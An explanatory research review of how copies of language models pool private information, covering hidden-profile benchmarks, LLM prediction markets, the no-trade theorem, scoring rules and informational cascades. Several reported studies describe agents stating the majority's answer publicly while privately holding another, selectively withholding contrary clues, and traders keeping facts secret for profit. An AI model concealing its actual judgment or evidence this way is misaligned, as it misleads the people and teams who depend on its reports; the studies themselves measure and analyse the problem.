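Copies that hold different evidence can gain from discussion, but only if they pass on what they know. In a further test with the same Llama model, one copy with all the evidence chose the right option 92.5% of the time. Five copies that each held part of it scored 18.2% after a debate, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The copies mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases.

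## Do copies share the facts that only some of them hold?

The copies in *PACE* that left private facts out of their debates failed in a way that psychologists have studied in people since the 1980s. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced a group task called a hidden profile, in which all members receive shared facts that favour a wrong option, and each member also receives facts that nobody else has. The group can identify the right option only by combining the private facts.

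Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 25 years of these experiments in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones, and chose the right option significantly less often than groups whose members all had every fact (summarised by Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026, in *Consilience*).

Some of this bias would arise even if people chose what to say at random. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know would then come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows.

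*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts the hidden profile into HiddenBench, a test for language models. Each group consists of copies of one model that differ only in the facts in their contexts.

### An evacuation with four private facts

In one task, four community leaders must choose where to evacuate a village. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one fact that the others don't.

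| Destination | What all four know | What only one of them knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there. Its hotels are ready, with supplies. | Leader 1: the river is just below the bridge. Leader 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there. It offers shelter and volunteers. | Leader 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Leader 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck. |
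| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. Its school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. | Nothing |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. But the first two private facts together mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the other two together mean that fire has cut off the tunnel, so the driveway to North Hill is the only safe route left. None of the four facts rules out a route by itself, so the two facts in each pair are complements, like the two coins.

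Before anyone speaks, the leaders are therefore likely to favour a wrong destination, and they may well all favour the same one. A vote would then select it.

Li and colleagues gave this task and two others to 96 people in groups of four, who had 15 minutes to chat and earned money for a correct answer. They then gave the same three tasks to groups of four copies of GPT-4.1. The table shows the share of members who chose the right option.

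| Group | Own facts only, before discussion | Own facts only, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| Copies of GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The copies were better than the people at using a complete set of facts but worse at assembling one. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between performance with partial information and performance with full information for the people, and 31% for the copies.

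### Fifteen models on 65 tasks

HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three of them and adapted five from experiments on people. They kept another 57 from 200 candidates that GPT-4.1 generated. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one member's share of them.

Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, groups with the facts divided among their members averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single copies with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Every task has at least three options, so the groups did about as well as someone picking one of three at random.

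Results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion, compared with 98.1% for a single copy with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% after discussion. Discussion made no difference to GPT-5 nano's score, and groups of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points below a single copy with all the facts. So how well a model solved the tasks alone was a poor predictor of how well its copies would pool their facts.

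Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four, 6 in groups of five, 20 in groups of six and less than 1 in groups of seven. The decline isn't steady, and each group size had different tasks, with only five tasks for each of the three largest sizes. But we should expect some decline if a group needs every private fact. If each fact had an independent 80% chance of coming up, a group of three would have all three facts 51% of the time, and a group of seven would have all seven 21% of the time.

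More discussion didn't reliably help. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 11% after 5 rounds, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20, although the drop between 15 and 20 rounds could be due to chance. Asking the copies to be cooperative or to reason step by step left the score at 20% to 24%.

### Combining facts or disclosing them?

A group can fail because its members don't disclose their facts or because they can't combine the facts they hear. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks. In one version, a program added all of each copy's facts to its first message. In another, an extra copy summarised the discussion after every round. In a third, they asked each copy, for two rounds, to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each copy then summed up the strongest evidence and voted.

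| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Summary after every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| All facts disclosed at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The copies nearly always found the right answer when they could see all the facts. They were able to combine the facts but hadn't volunteered those that only some of them held. A summary barely helped GPT-4.1 because the summary could include only what a copy had already said.

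The size of the improvement is less certain than the scores with full disclosure. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored about 34% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55% after ordinary discussion, far higher than in the first row of the table, so the 18 tasks may have been unusually hard for groups. Even if the higher scores are used as the baseline, full disclosure would remove most of the failures.

Babu and colleagues also had copies discuss HiddenBench tasks, but let a program steer the conversation. After each message, every agent gives its probability for each option. The program estimates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, and whether the last message added a new fact. It then chooses who should respond and asks for a challenge to the leading answer, an explanation of a disagreement, a new fact, or evidence from an agent that has said little.

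The experiment covered 12 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from 2026. Discussion in fixed turns averaged 26%, while the best version of the program, which followed simple rules, averaged 83%. Agents who had all the facts and voted without discussion averaged 70%. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version of the program for that model matched or beat the score its agents got when they had all the facts. Groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every task.

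Babu and colleagues suggest that models can overlook evidence when it arrives all at once, and that taking it in stages helps.

The full method takes a lot of compute, because it can try out every possible request before choosing one. A version without this step did about as well, averaging 84% over 15 models. Removing any one of the four requests lowered accuracy by less than five points on average, so much of the benefit may come simply from asking agents for evidence. Unlike the HiddenBench prompts, the method's prompts also label some facts as visible only to the agent, which may account for some of the improvement.

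### Do mixed groups share more?

Mixing different models can improve a vote, but it is less clear why it would make agents disclose more. The copies in a hidden profile task already have different facts, and they fail because they don't mention them.

Babu and colleagues provide a rough comparison between same-model and mixed groups of four agents on the 58 HiddenBench tasks. The four same-model groups each used copies of one model (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 or Mistral-24B). In the mixed groups, one agent ran each of these models, and the researchers rotated which model received which facts. Averaged over the four versions of the steering program, the same-model groups were right 90% of the time and the mixed groups 88%.

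Copies were therefore no worse than mixed groups in this experiment. But the program asked for evidence throughout, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen in free discussion. Accuracy also depended on which model held which facts. With one version of the program, rotating the facts among the same four models changed it from 83% to 93%.

### Why don't copies volunteer their facts?

One likely reason is that nobody told the copies their facts differed. The HiddenBench prompts list the facts each copy has received and call for replies of one or two sentences. A copy that assumed everyone had the same list would have no reason to recite it. When Li and colleagues told copies of GPT-4.1 that their information differed, accuracy on the three original tasks rose from 23% to 37%. An instruction to share everything raised it to 47%, but a copy with all the facts achieved 73%, so the lack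 of warning explains only part of the failure.

A further conjecture is that copies actively assume the other copies have the same context as they do. The closest evidence comes from a word game in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must pick the same word without communicating. One word fits the first copy's profession, one fits the second's, one loosely fits both, and one is unrelated to either. If neither copy knows the other's profession, the unrelated word is the sensible choice.

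Most of the 14 models did very badly in this version, usually because at least one player chose a word that suited its own profession, even though the prompt said exactly who knew what. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, coordinated almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt asked it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models were small, and the game doesn't involve sharing facts, so the results show only that models can make this kind of mistake.

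*EnactToM* (2026) describes a failure that is harder to explain by saying the fact seemed unimportant. Its agents act in simulated homes, and in one task three of them must put a picture frame in the right cabinet. Only one agent knows which cabinet, and it can't enter the room, so it should tell a partner at once. The paper lists this task among its examples of agents failing to relay critical information.

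Copies may also hide their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, ran teams of copies of nine models in August and September 2026. In each round, each copy could state an answer and reveal at most one private clue. The researchers also asked each copy for an answer in a separate query hidden from the others, and compared the two answers.

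They use a simple model to predict when a few copies with the right answer can win over a wrong majority. Let c be the probability that a copy that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer instead of its own. Let a be the probability that it then also gives the majority's answer in private. Finally, let γ be the net rate at which openly stated disagreement leads copies to the right answer. When almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of copies with the right answer by

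1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority's share grows only if c, the fraction of the time that copies conceal their disagreement, is below γ / (γ + a). For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is 55%. With these values, the correct minority grows by 16% per round if copies conceal their disagreement 40% of the time, but shrinks by 17% if they conceal it 70% of the time.

As the model predicts, teams gained less from discussion the further their concealment rate was above the threshold. This was true on the researchers' own hidden-profile tasks, on HiddenBench and on a medical test, but unclear on a fourth set of questions. Telling copies to answer honestly reduced concealment, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. But when the researchers forced copies of four models to always state their own answers, only the GPT-4o mini teams gained more from discussion. The other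 three models already gave much the same answers in public as in private.

The model tracks only answers, and teams recovered from a wrong majority more often than it predicted. They recovered when members shared their private clues with the others.

Mansuri and colleagues found that models that reason before answering tended to share clues that supported their current answer and withhold clues that pointed to other answers. This is especially harmful in a hidden profile, where a copy's first answer is usually wrong. GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model from 2024, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, but was worse at drawing the right conclusion from it. In a reasoning model, turning reasoning off increased the benefit of discussion, because copies became less likely to adopt the majority's answer in private.

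### When copies know that their information differs

Copies can fail to exchange information well even when they obviously hold different information. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) has two copies of the same model play games in which each sees something the other can't. In one game, each copy has a position from the same chess game, and they must work out which came first. Comparing the number of pieces usually settles it, since captured pieces never return to the board. Gemini 2.5 Pro used this method, but the other four models tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen-VL 8B and Gemma 3 12B) did not.

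Each player could use up to 128 tokens, split evenly over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. More turns needn't hurt, because players can always divide a long message into shorter ones. More turns should help if one player can ask a question so that the other doesn't have to describe everything.

In most of the games, more turns did not improve results. On questions about a pair of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning was right 61.5% of the time with two turns and 58.8% with sixteen. Without reasoning, it improved from 53.2% to 59.3%. When one player had to describe a picture for the other to pick out of a set, every model got worse with more turns. The main problem was that the players stopped too early. In the version with photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its sixteen turns on average.

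In one game, two players each have a table of people and must find the one person who appears in both. Models clearly did better with extra turns, but they mostly guessed names until they found a match. With sixteen turns, a program that proposed people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

In the chess game, Gemini players accepted wrong suggestions far less often than right ones, so they weren't simply deferring to each other. People playing a similar picture game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time and used only about 60 words per picture between them. These people spoke aloud and had different rules, so the comparison with the models is rough.

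### Results from late 2026

Copies of newer models share more of the facts that only some of them hold, but the result still depends on the procedure. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) tested four copies of Qwen3.8-27B on HiddenBench.

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copies post messages on a shared board | 36.9% |
| Two rounds of debate | 68.8% |
| Three rounds of debate, after being told that the facts are split | 84.1% |
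| Each copy passes on its own private facts | 95.9% |
| One copy has all the facts, with the same token budget | 94.2% |

Copies that debated normally for two rounds scored slightly higher than the best model in the original HiddenBench study. Telling copies that their facts differed probably helped further, but those copies also had an extra round, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. When the copies passed on their private facts, the group did about as well as one copy that had all the facts.

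According to He, Cai and colleagues, debate gives weaker results because copies report conclusions drawn from incomplete facts, and other copies adopt these conclusions without getting the facts they lack.

Training can reduce the problem. The researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3.5-9B on messages from its own groups that had passed an automatic check, using no human-written answers. After five rounds, the groups' accuracy on hidden-profile tasks had risen from 51% to 89%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used the same 200 tasks to choose between versions of the model. Still, a trained copy working alone with its share of the facts was right less than 18% of the time, so most of the groups' success must have come from pooling.

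HiddenBench gives each copy a short list of facts. In real work, copies more often have long documents and must first notice which facts matter. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) builds problems of this kind from contracts, financial filings, medical papers and computer code. For each problem, it identifies a minimal set of facts that together settle the answer. If any one of them is missing, the answer stays open.

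Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, dividing these facts among a team led to a success rate 22.9 percentage points lower than giving them all to one copy. The rate fell by a further 19.9 points when the team members had to find the facts in the documents themselves. A coordinator in these teams decided whom to ask, and narrow questions could leave facts unshared even when every member spoke.

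Very short messages also limited what teams could share. With GPT-5.5, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased success on two sets of legal problems from 55% to 79%, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

Longer discussions can also make teams less successful when they add irrelevant material. Park and colleagues tested this on 44 tax problems with two Qwen3 models and GPT-5.5, in teams where some members had none of the key facts. When those members had no documents, the team succeeded 70% of the time. When they had documents and commented on them, success fell to 21%, even though the messages with the key facts were still there. Deleting the comments brought it back to 69%.

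## Can copies pool information by trading with one another?

A market lets copies pool what they know without reporting it. Each copy can buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if some claim is true, and the ticket price serves as the group's probability for the claim. A copy with a private fact that supports the claim can profit by buying, which raises the price, so the fact can influence the group's answer even if the copy never mentions it. That might help groups like the ones that failed at hidden profiles. But agents who reason perfectly from a shared prior should refuse to bet against each other, however much their evidence differs.

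### Why a bet between rational agents unravels

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved this result, the no-trade theorem. They illustrate it with a bet between two agents, which works as follows if the bet is about machines. Someone picks one of 100 machines at random. The machines come from five batches, and Alice and Bob both know this table:

| Batch | Faulty | Sound | What Alice learns | What Bob learns |
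|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Under the bet, Bob pays Alice $1 if the machine is faulty, and Alice pays Bob $1 if it is sound. The bet goes ahead only if both accept.

Suppose the machine comes from batch 3. Alice knows that it is from batch 3 or 4, where 20 of the 30 machines are faulty, so the bet looks good to her. Bob knows that it is from batch 2 or 3, where 20 of the 30 are sound, so the bet looks good to him too. Alice can work out that Bob would want to accept whether the machine is from batch 3 or batch 4. If it were from batch 4, he would know only that it was from batch 4 or 5, where 25 of the 45 machines are sound. She therefore seems to learn nothing from his acceptance.

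Working inward from the two ends of the table shows why the bet fails. If the machine is from batch 1, Bob knows it is probably faulty and refuses. So when Alice knows it is from batch 1 or 2, she should refuse, because Bob will accept only if it is from batch 2, where three quarters of the machines are sound. At the other end, Alice refuses if the machine is from batch 5. So when Bob knows it is from batch 4 or 5, he should refuse, because Alice will accept only if it is from batch 4, where three quarters are faulty.

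When the machine is from batch 3, Alice realises that Bob would refuse if it were from batch 4, so the bet can go ahead only if it is from batch 3, where half are faulty. Bob reaches the same conclusion. Neither expects to gain, so both refuse if they dislike risk even slightly.

The general theorem covers any number of traders and has three conditions. No trader enjoys risk for its own sake. The traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all before their private observations arrive. They also agree on how probable each observation is if the claim is true, and on how probable it is if the claim is false. Under these conditions, if it is common knowledge after the observations arrive that a trade is possible and acceptable to everyone, every trader must be indifferent to it. If all of them strictly dislike risk, they don't trade at all.

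The proof resembles Aumann's. Suppose such a trade left someone better off, and let C be the set of states that defines common knowledge. Before observing anything, the traders could have signed a contract to make this trade whenever the true state was in C. Since C consists of whole cells of each trader's partition, and no trader expects to lose in any of those cells, nobody would have objected to the contract and someone would have wanted it. This contradicts the assumption that the traders had already made every exchange that someone wanted and nobody objected to.

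The condition about evidence is weaker than a shared prior. Alice could start at 20% and Bob at 40%, as long as both think a faulty machine is four times as likely as a sound one to be flagged. They would have bet on their different priors before the test, and the result gives them no reason to bet again. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) studies agents who have different priors and may not yet have bet on them. Their disagreement still can't be common knowledge if one of them would be certain of the answer in some state in C. If that agent's estimate were common knowledge, it would be the same throughout C, so the agent would have to be certain everywhere in C.

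The theorem does allow trade for reasons other than information, such as insurance. Copies of one model might have such reasons if their prompts give them different attitudes to risk. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, prompted half of the language-model traders to have a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one, to vary their behavior.

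### Prices can move without a trade

Alice and Bob can pool their evidence without betting, by telling each other what price they consider fair. Suppose the machine is from batch 3. Given only her own evidence, Alice quotes 67 cents for a ticket on a fault. She would have quoted 56 cents for batch 1 or 2 and 20 cents for batch 5, so Bob can infer that it is batch 3 or 4. He already knows that it isn't batch 4, so he quotes 50 cents. He would have quoted 75 cents for batch 4, so Alice now knows the batch too, and both have the answer they would reach with all the evidence.

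Refusing the original $1 bet reveals nothing about the batch, because fully rational agents who dislike risk would refuse it whatever the batch was. A quoted price can reveal more, because it can differ between cases that lead to the same refusal.

Milgrom and Stokey also proved that when a market reopens after traders have made private observations, there is always an equilibrium in which the change in price reveals everything their combined evidence shows about the claim. In this equilibrium, the new price implies odds equal to the old odds times the likelihood ratio of all the evidence together. If a ticket on the faulty machine costs 20 cents and two traders then see independent flags, the odds rise sixteenfold, from 1/4 to 4, and the price rises to 80 cents. Traders who started from different priors can each multiply their own odds by the same 16.

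Other equilibria may be less informative. In the example of the two fair coins, a ticket that pays $1 if they match can stay at 50 cents forever, because Alice and Bob both consider that price fair. The no-trade theorem also doesn't explain how evidence gets into the price. Milgrom and Stokey note that explaining this requires a model of how traders set prices.

### Who would gather the evidence?

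*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market where traders can pay to learn part of an asset's future return, while those who don't pay see only its price. If the price immediately revealed everything the paying traders learned, they couldn't profit from it, so nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and the first trader to pay could profit. A market with perfectly revealing prices and costly evidence therefore has no equilibrium.

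Their solution is for prices to reveal only part of the evidence. In the model, random changes in the asset's supply also move its price, so uninformed traders can't be sure why it rose. Traders keep buying evidence until informed traders, after paying for it, do only as well as uninformed ones. Cheaper evidence makes prices more informative. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve, more randomness in supply leads more traders to buy evidence, which exactly offsets the added randomness and leaves prices as informative as before.

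Their argument depends on each trader wanting to keep the profit. Suppose a test costs $1 of computing time and improves a team's decision by $10. A copy that works for the team should run the test even if every other copy will see the result for free. A bet between copies with the same goal would be pointless, since it would only move money within the team. The copies would still need to coordinate, because several might run the same test, or each might leave it to another. A developer can solve this by assigning the tests.

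However, copies with the same weights don't necessarily have the same goal. If the developer tells each copy to maximise its own trading profit, each copy has a reason to keep its evidence private until it has traded.

### How a market scoring rule pays for trades

The no-trade theorem doesn't apply if someone is willing to lose money to learn the traders' information. A market scoring rule, a mechanism that Robin Hanson developed in the 2000s, makes this payment automatically. The market maker is a program that sets a starting price and lets each trader in turn move it. A trader who moves the price from p to q receives

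b × ln(q / p) if the claim is true, and

b × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it is false,

where b sets the size of the stakes and a negative amount is a loss. A trader who cares only about the average profit from this one trade does best by moving the price to its own probability.

Suppose b is $100 and the price for the faulty machine starts at the prior, 20%. Alice has seen a flag, which multiplies the odds by 4, so she moves the price to 50%. She will gain $92 if the machine is faulty and lose $47 if it is sound, for an expected profit of $22. Bob has a flag from an independent test, so he multiplies the odds by 4 again and moves the price to 80%, for an expected profit of $19. If Carol knows she read the same test as Bob, she leaves the price alone and earns nothing.

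The market maker takes the other side of Alice's and Bob's trades, so neither needs to find another trader. It can lose at most $161 in this example. It pays traders for moving the price towards the truth, so they can profit from gathering evidence if they trade on it before someone else does.

Carol's case also shows that a price alone doesn't solve the problem of shared evidence. If she wrongly believed her test was independent, she would move the price to 94%.

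### Which claims can a market settle?

A trader who gets several turns might profit by misleading the others first and correcting the price later. Ostrovsky (2012) proved that such strategies can't prevent pooling in the long run if the security, the ticket being traded, has a property called separability. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) applies this result to language models. If the ticket is separable, the traders' combined evidence settles its value, and trading never ends, then the price converges to the true value in every Nash equilibrium, where no trader can gain by being the only one to change strategy. This is true for every prior, every starting price and every scoring rule that makes honest reporting strictly best for a one-off trade.

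A ticket is separable if traders can't get stuck at a wrong price. More precisely, it is not separable if, for some prior and some price v, every trader estimates the ticket's value as v in every state the prior allows, but the ticket is worth something else in at least one of those states.

The ticket on matching coins isn't separable, because with fair coins both traders put the chance of a match at 50% in all four states, even though the ticket is worth either $0 or $1 in each. It remains non-separable even if the actual coins land heads 51% of the time, because separability requires that this not happen under any prior, including the fair-coin one.

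By contrast, a ticket that pays only if both coins land heads is separable. Suppose the traders were stuck at some price and at least one tail was still possible. A trader who saw a tail would know the ticket was worthless, so the price would have to be 0. Two heads would then have to be impossible, because a trader who saw heads and thought the other coin might match would value the ticket above 0. The price of 0 is therefore correct.

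Separability can also be checked with a kind of weighted vote. A ticket that pays $0 or $1 is separable if and only if, for every price in between, each trader can be given a score that depends only on that trader's observation, so that the scores add up to a positive number when the ticket is worth $1 and a negative number when it is worth $0. This is impossible for matching coins. The two traders' scores would have to add up to a positive number for heads–heads and tails–tails, and to a negative number for heads–tails and tails–heads. But the two matching outcomes together use the same four scores as the two non-matching ones, so both pairs must have the same total.

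### Traders who reason from different models

People do trade in prediction markets, so they can't all be perfect Bayesians with the same prior and the same understanding of the world. *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019) studies traders who differ in which facts they consider relevant. For example, one investor predicts a share price from the company's accounts, while another uses only past prices. Each correctly interprets the facts they consider relevant, as if they had unlimited records, but ignores the rest.

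Suppose a machine fails exactly when it is both hot and overloaded. Each condition is present half the time, independently of the other. Alice considers only heat, and Bob considers only load. Alice knows from the records that half of hot machines fail, and Bob knows that half of overloaded ones do. If a machine is hot but not overloaded, she puts the probability of failure at 50% and he puts it at 0%. Neither changes their estimate after hearing the other's, because each considers the other's evidence irrelevant. Both would be willing to trade a ticket that pays $1 if the machine fails, with Alice buying it from Bob for 25 cents.

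If the machine is both hot and overloaded, it is certain to fail, but both agents put the chance at 50%, so no average of their estimates can be right. Mailath and Samuelson find more generally that the differences that make trade possible usually rule out perfect pooling. The average can still come close to the right estimate if the agents together have enough information and their models lead them to interpret it in similar ways.

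Copies with the same instructions probably consider the same facts relevant, so disagreement about relevance would give them little reason to trade. A developer could create such disagreement by telling some copies to judge a company by its accounts and others to study its share price. The copies would then trade more, but the price they reached might be less accurate than the answer of one copy that considered both the accounts and the share price.

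### Three AI traders and three private facts

Galanis tested whether language models can pool information through a market scoring rule. The agents had private observations, unlike the copies in the markets of Begin and colleagues. Three agents took turns to trade on whether a company's profits would exceed £1 million. Sales in each of three countries had a 50% chance of having passed a target, and these three results together determined the answer. All the agents knew these rules.

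The task had four versions, all with separable tickets. The last column shows how the price should move if each trader in turn sets it to the right probability.

| Version | The answer is yes if | What each trader knows | Ideal price after each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two countries passed | One country's result | 75%, 100%, 100% |
| Medium | All three passed | One country's result | 25%, 50%, 0% |
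| Hard | All three passed | One country's result | 25%, 50%, 100% |
| Very hard | Exactly two passed | The results of two countries | 50%, 50%, 0% |

In the medium version, the third trader's country had missed its target, so that trader knew the answer immediately. In the other three versions, all the countries had met their targets.

The very hard version is based on the same puzzle as the messy diners. Each trader knows the results for two countries, both of which passed, but not the third. The answer is yes if the remaining country missed its target and no if it passed, so the first trader sets the price to 50%. This shows the others that the two countries it can see didn't both miss, because it would then have known the answer was no. The second trader also leaves the price at 50%. If the third trader's unknown country had missed, the second trader could have worked out the answer from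 that and the first trader's price. The third trader can therefore infer that this country passed and that the answer is no.

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with 12 teams. Eight teams each consisted of three copies of one model, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 3 Flash, and four mixed models. The markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, with one trade per round. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a final price counts as correct if it was within 10 percentage points of the right answer.

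| Version | Median probability of the right answer, January | Correct prices, January | Correct prices, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Nearly 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Medium | Nearly 100% | 69% | 100% |
| Hard | 73% | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 50% | 19% | 17% |

The stronger models did better in the first three versions but not in the last one, where they mainly made less extreme mistakes. The share of prices at least 90 points from the right answer fell from 30% to 10%, while the share within 10 points of 50% rose from 38% to 66%. A price near 50% is safer for someone who relies on it, but it contains almost none of the traders' information.

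People have similar difficulties. Galanis cites experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Galanis also cites a 2021 analysis by Page and Siemroth of 664 markets with human traders, in which prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information.

A price can be correct even if the traders didn't pool their information successfully. In one market from the easy version, whose transcript Galanis prints, the first trader put the probability of yes at 75% but bought enough shares to push the price to nearly 100%. It wrote that this price was still below its own estimate. The other two traders then bought more. On its next turn, the first trader couldn't tell whether they had their own evidence for yes or were reacting to its purchase. The right answer was yes, so the market succeeded even though the first trade moved the price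 much further than the evidence justified.

Each version also used only one set of sales results, so traders who tended to buy "yes" would do well in the easy and hard versions even if they didn't understand the evidence. Prices in the weakest teams' markets drifted towards about 75% in both the hard and very hard versions, although the answer was yes in one and no in the other. The medium version is a better test of accuracy because the answer was no, but the third trader in that version could get it right without learning anything from the others.

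### Did messages or mixed teams help?

Traders could post public comments in half of the set-ups, but this did not significantly affect accuracy. Comments should make no difference to ideal traders, because prices alone should eventually reveal everything. But these traders often failed to reach the right price, and three honest sentences would have been enough to determine the answer in every version.

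The likely reason is that sharing facts could reduce a trader's own payoff, which the prompts told each trader to maximise. The traders often withheld their facts, and their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 84 for their private notes. Galanis told a later set of traders the earlier experiment's findings, including that comments had no effect on accuracy. These traders revealed even less, and their prices were no more accurate. The copies in HiddenBench also failed to share facts, but they had no incentive to withhold them.

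The traders weren't skilled at keeping secrets for profit either. A trader loses nothing by revealing its facts on its last turn, because nothing the others learn after that can reduce its profit. Yet the first and second traders were hardly more open on their last turns. Disclosure increased in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market, even when the market had more rounds left. The third trader always acted in those rounds, so the pattern may partly reflect its place in the turn order.

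The experiment can't establish whether copies are better or worse than different models at inferring one another's evidence from trades, because there were only four mixed teams in January, each with its models in a fixed trading order. Galanis measured the spread of each team's scores on an index of model capability, so a team of three copies had a spread of zero. A larger spread was associated with smaller errors among the worst fifth of markets, but it had no significant effect on the average or median market. Teams with a higher average score did better on average, mainly because they made fewer extreme errors.

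## What should copies send one another?

In a prediction market, each copy tells the others little more than a single number. Copies on the same team could send less, such as just a verdict, or far more, such as their evidence, their full reasoning or the numbers inside the model. A longer message can contain more information, but it also takes up more of the reader's context and gives the reader more to misunderstand.

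### Verdicts and cascades

Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and copies judge it one after another. Each copy runs an independent test, which is right 70% of the time, and reads all the earlier verdicts. It then gives the more probable verdict, or goes by its own test if the two are equally likely.

The first copy reports what its test showed. The second does too, because if its test contradicts the first verdict, the two cancel out. But if the first two verdicts are both "faulty", the third copy should say "faulty" whatever its own test showed, since two tests outweigh one. The fourth copy can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third verdict and is in the same position as the third copy. It says "faulty" too, as does every later copy. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this process in 1992 and called it an informational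 cascade.

To find how often a cascade is wrong, take the verdicts in pairs. Both tests are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%. In the other 42% they disagree, which puts the next copy back where the first one started. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5%.

Adding more copies doesn't lower this figure. A cascade starts after 3.4 verdicts on average, and from then on the copies never learn what one another's tests showed. Even an infinite sequence of copies is right only 84.5% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a majority of five copies that vote without seeing one another's answers. A majority of 101 such copies is right more than 99.99% of the time. A developer who wants only verdicts should therefore collect them before any copy reads another's.

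Sending probabilities would also prevent the cascade. After two verdicts of "faulty", a third copy would put the probability of a fault at 93% if its own test also indicates a fault, and at 70% if it doesn't. Its verdict would be "faulty" either way, but the other copies could work out its test result from the percentage.

### What a verdict leaves out

Verdicts can lose information even when only two copies talk and both reason perfectly. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, illustrated here with a machine that has two pumps. The machine is safe to run unless both pumps have failed. There is a 10% chance that both have failed, a 30% chance that only the first has, a 30% chance that only the second has, and a 30% chance that both work.

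Alice inspects one of a machine's two pumps, and Bob inspects the other. If Alice's pump works, the machine is certainly safe. If it has failed, the machine is still 75% likely to be safe. She says "safe" either way, and so does Bob, so they run the machine even when both pumps have failed and it is unsafe. If Alice instead reported her probability that the machine is safe, "100%" or "75%", Bob would know whether her pump works, and together they would always judge the machine's safety correctly.

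The main model of Shi and colleagues, called chained parities, extends this to longer conversations. It represents problems where each step of reasoning builds on the one before. In a version with three fair coins, Alice sees the first and third coins and Bob sees the second. Heads counts as +1 and tails as −1. The probability that the answer to some question is yes is

0.5 + 0.20 × S₁ + 0.15 × S₂ + 0.10 × S₃,

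where S₁ is the first coin, S₂ is the product of the first two, and S₃ is the product of all three. Bob's coin tells him nothing about the answer until he knows the first coin, and Alice can't make use of the third until she knows his. If the coins land heads, tails, heads, the conversation goes as follows.

| Speaker | Estimate if they exchange probabilities | Estimate if they exchange verdicts | Verdict |
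|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Bob | 55% | 55% | Yes |
| Alice | 45% | 70% | Yes |

Bob infers from Alice's 70% that the first coin was heads. He replies 55%, but would have said 85% if his own coin had been heads, so Alice can work out his coin too. She then knows all three coins and reaches the full-information probability of 45%, which makes "no" the best verdict. If they exchange verdicts instead, Bob says "yes" whether he is at 55% or 85%, so Alice learns nothing about his coin.

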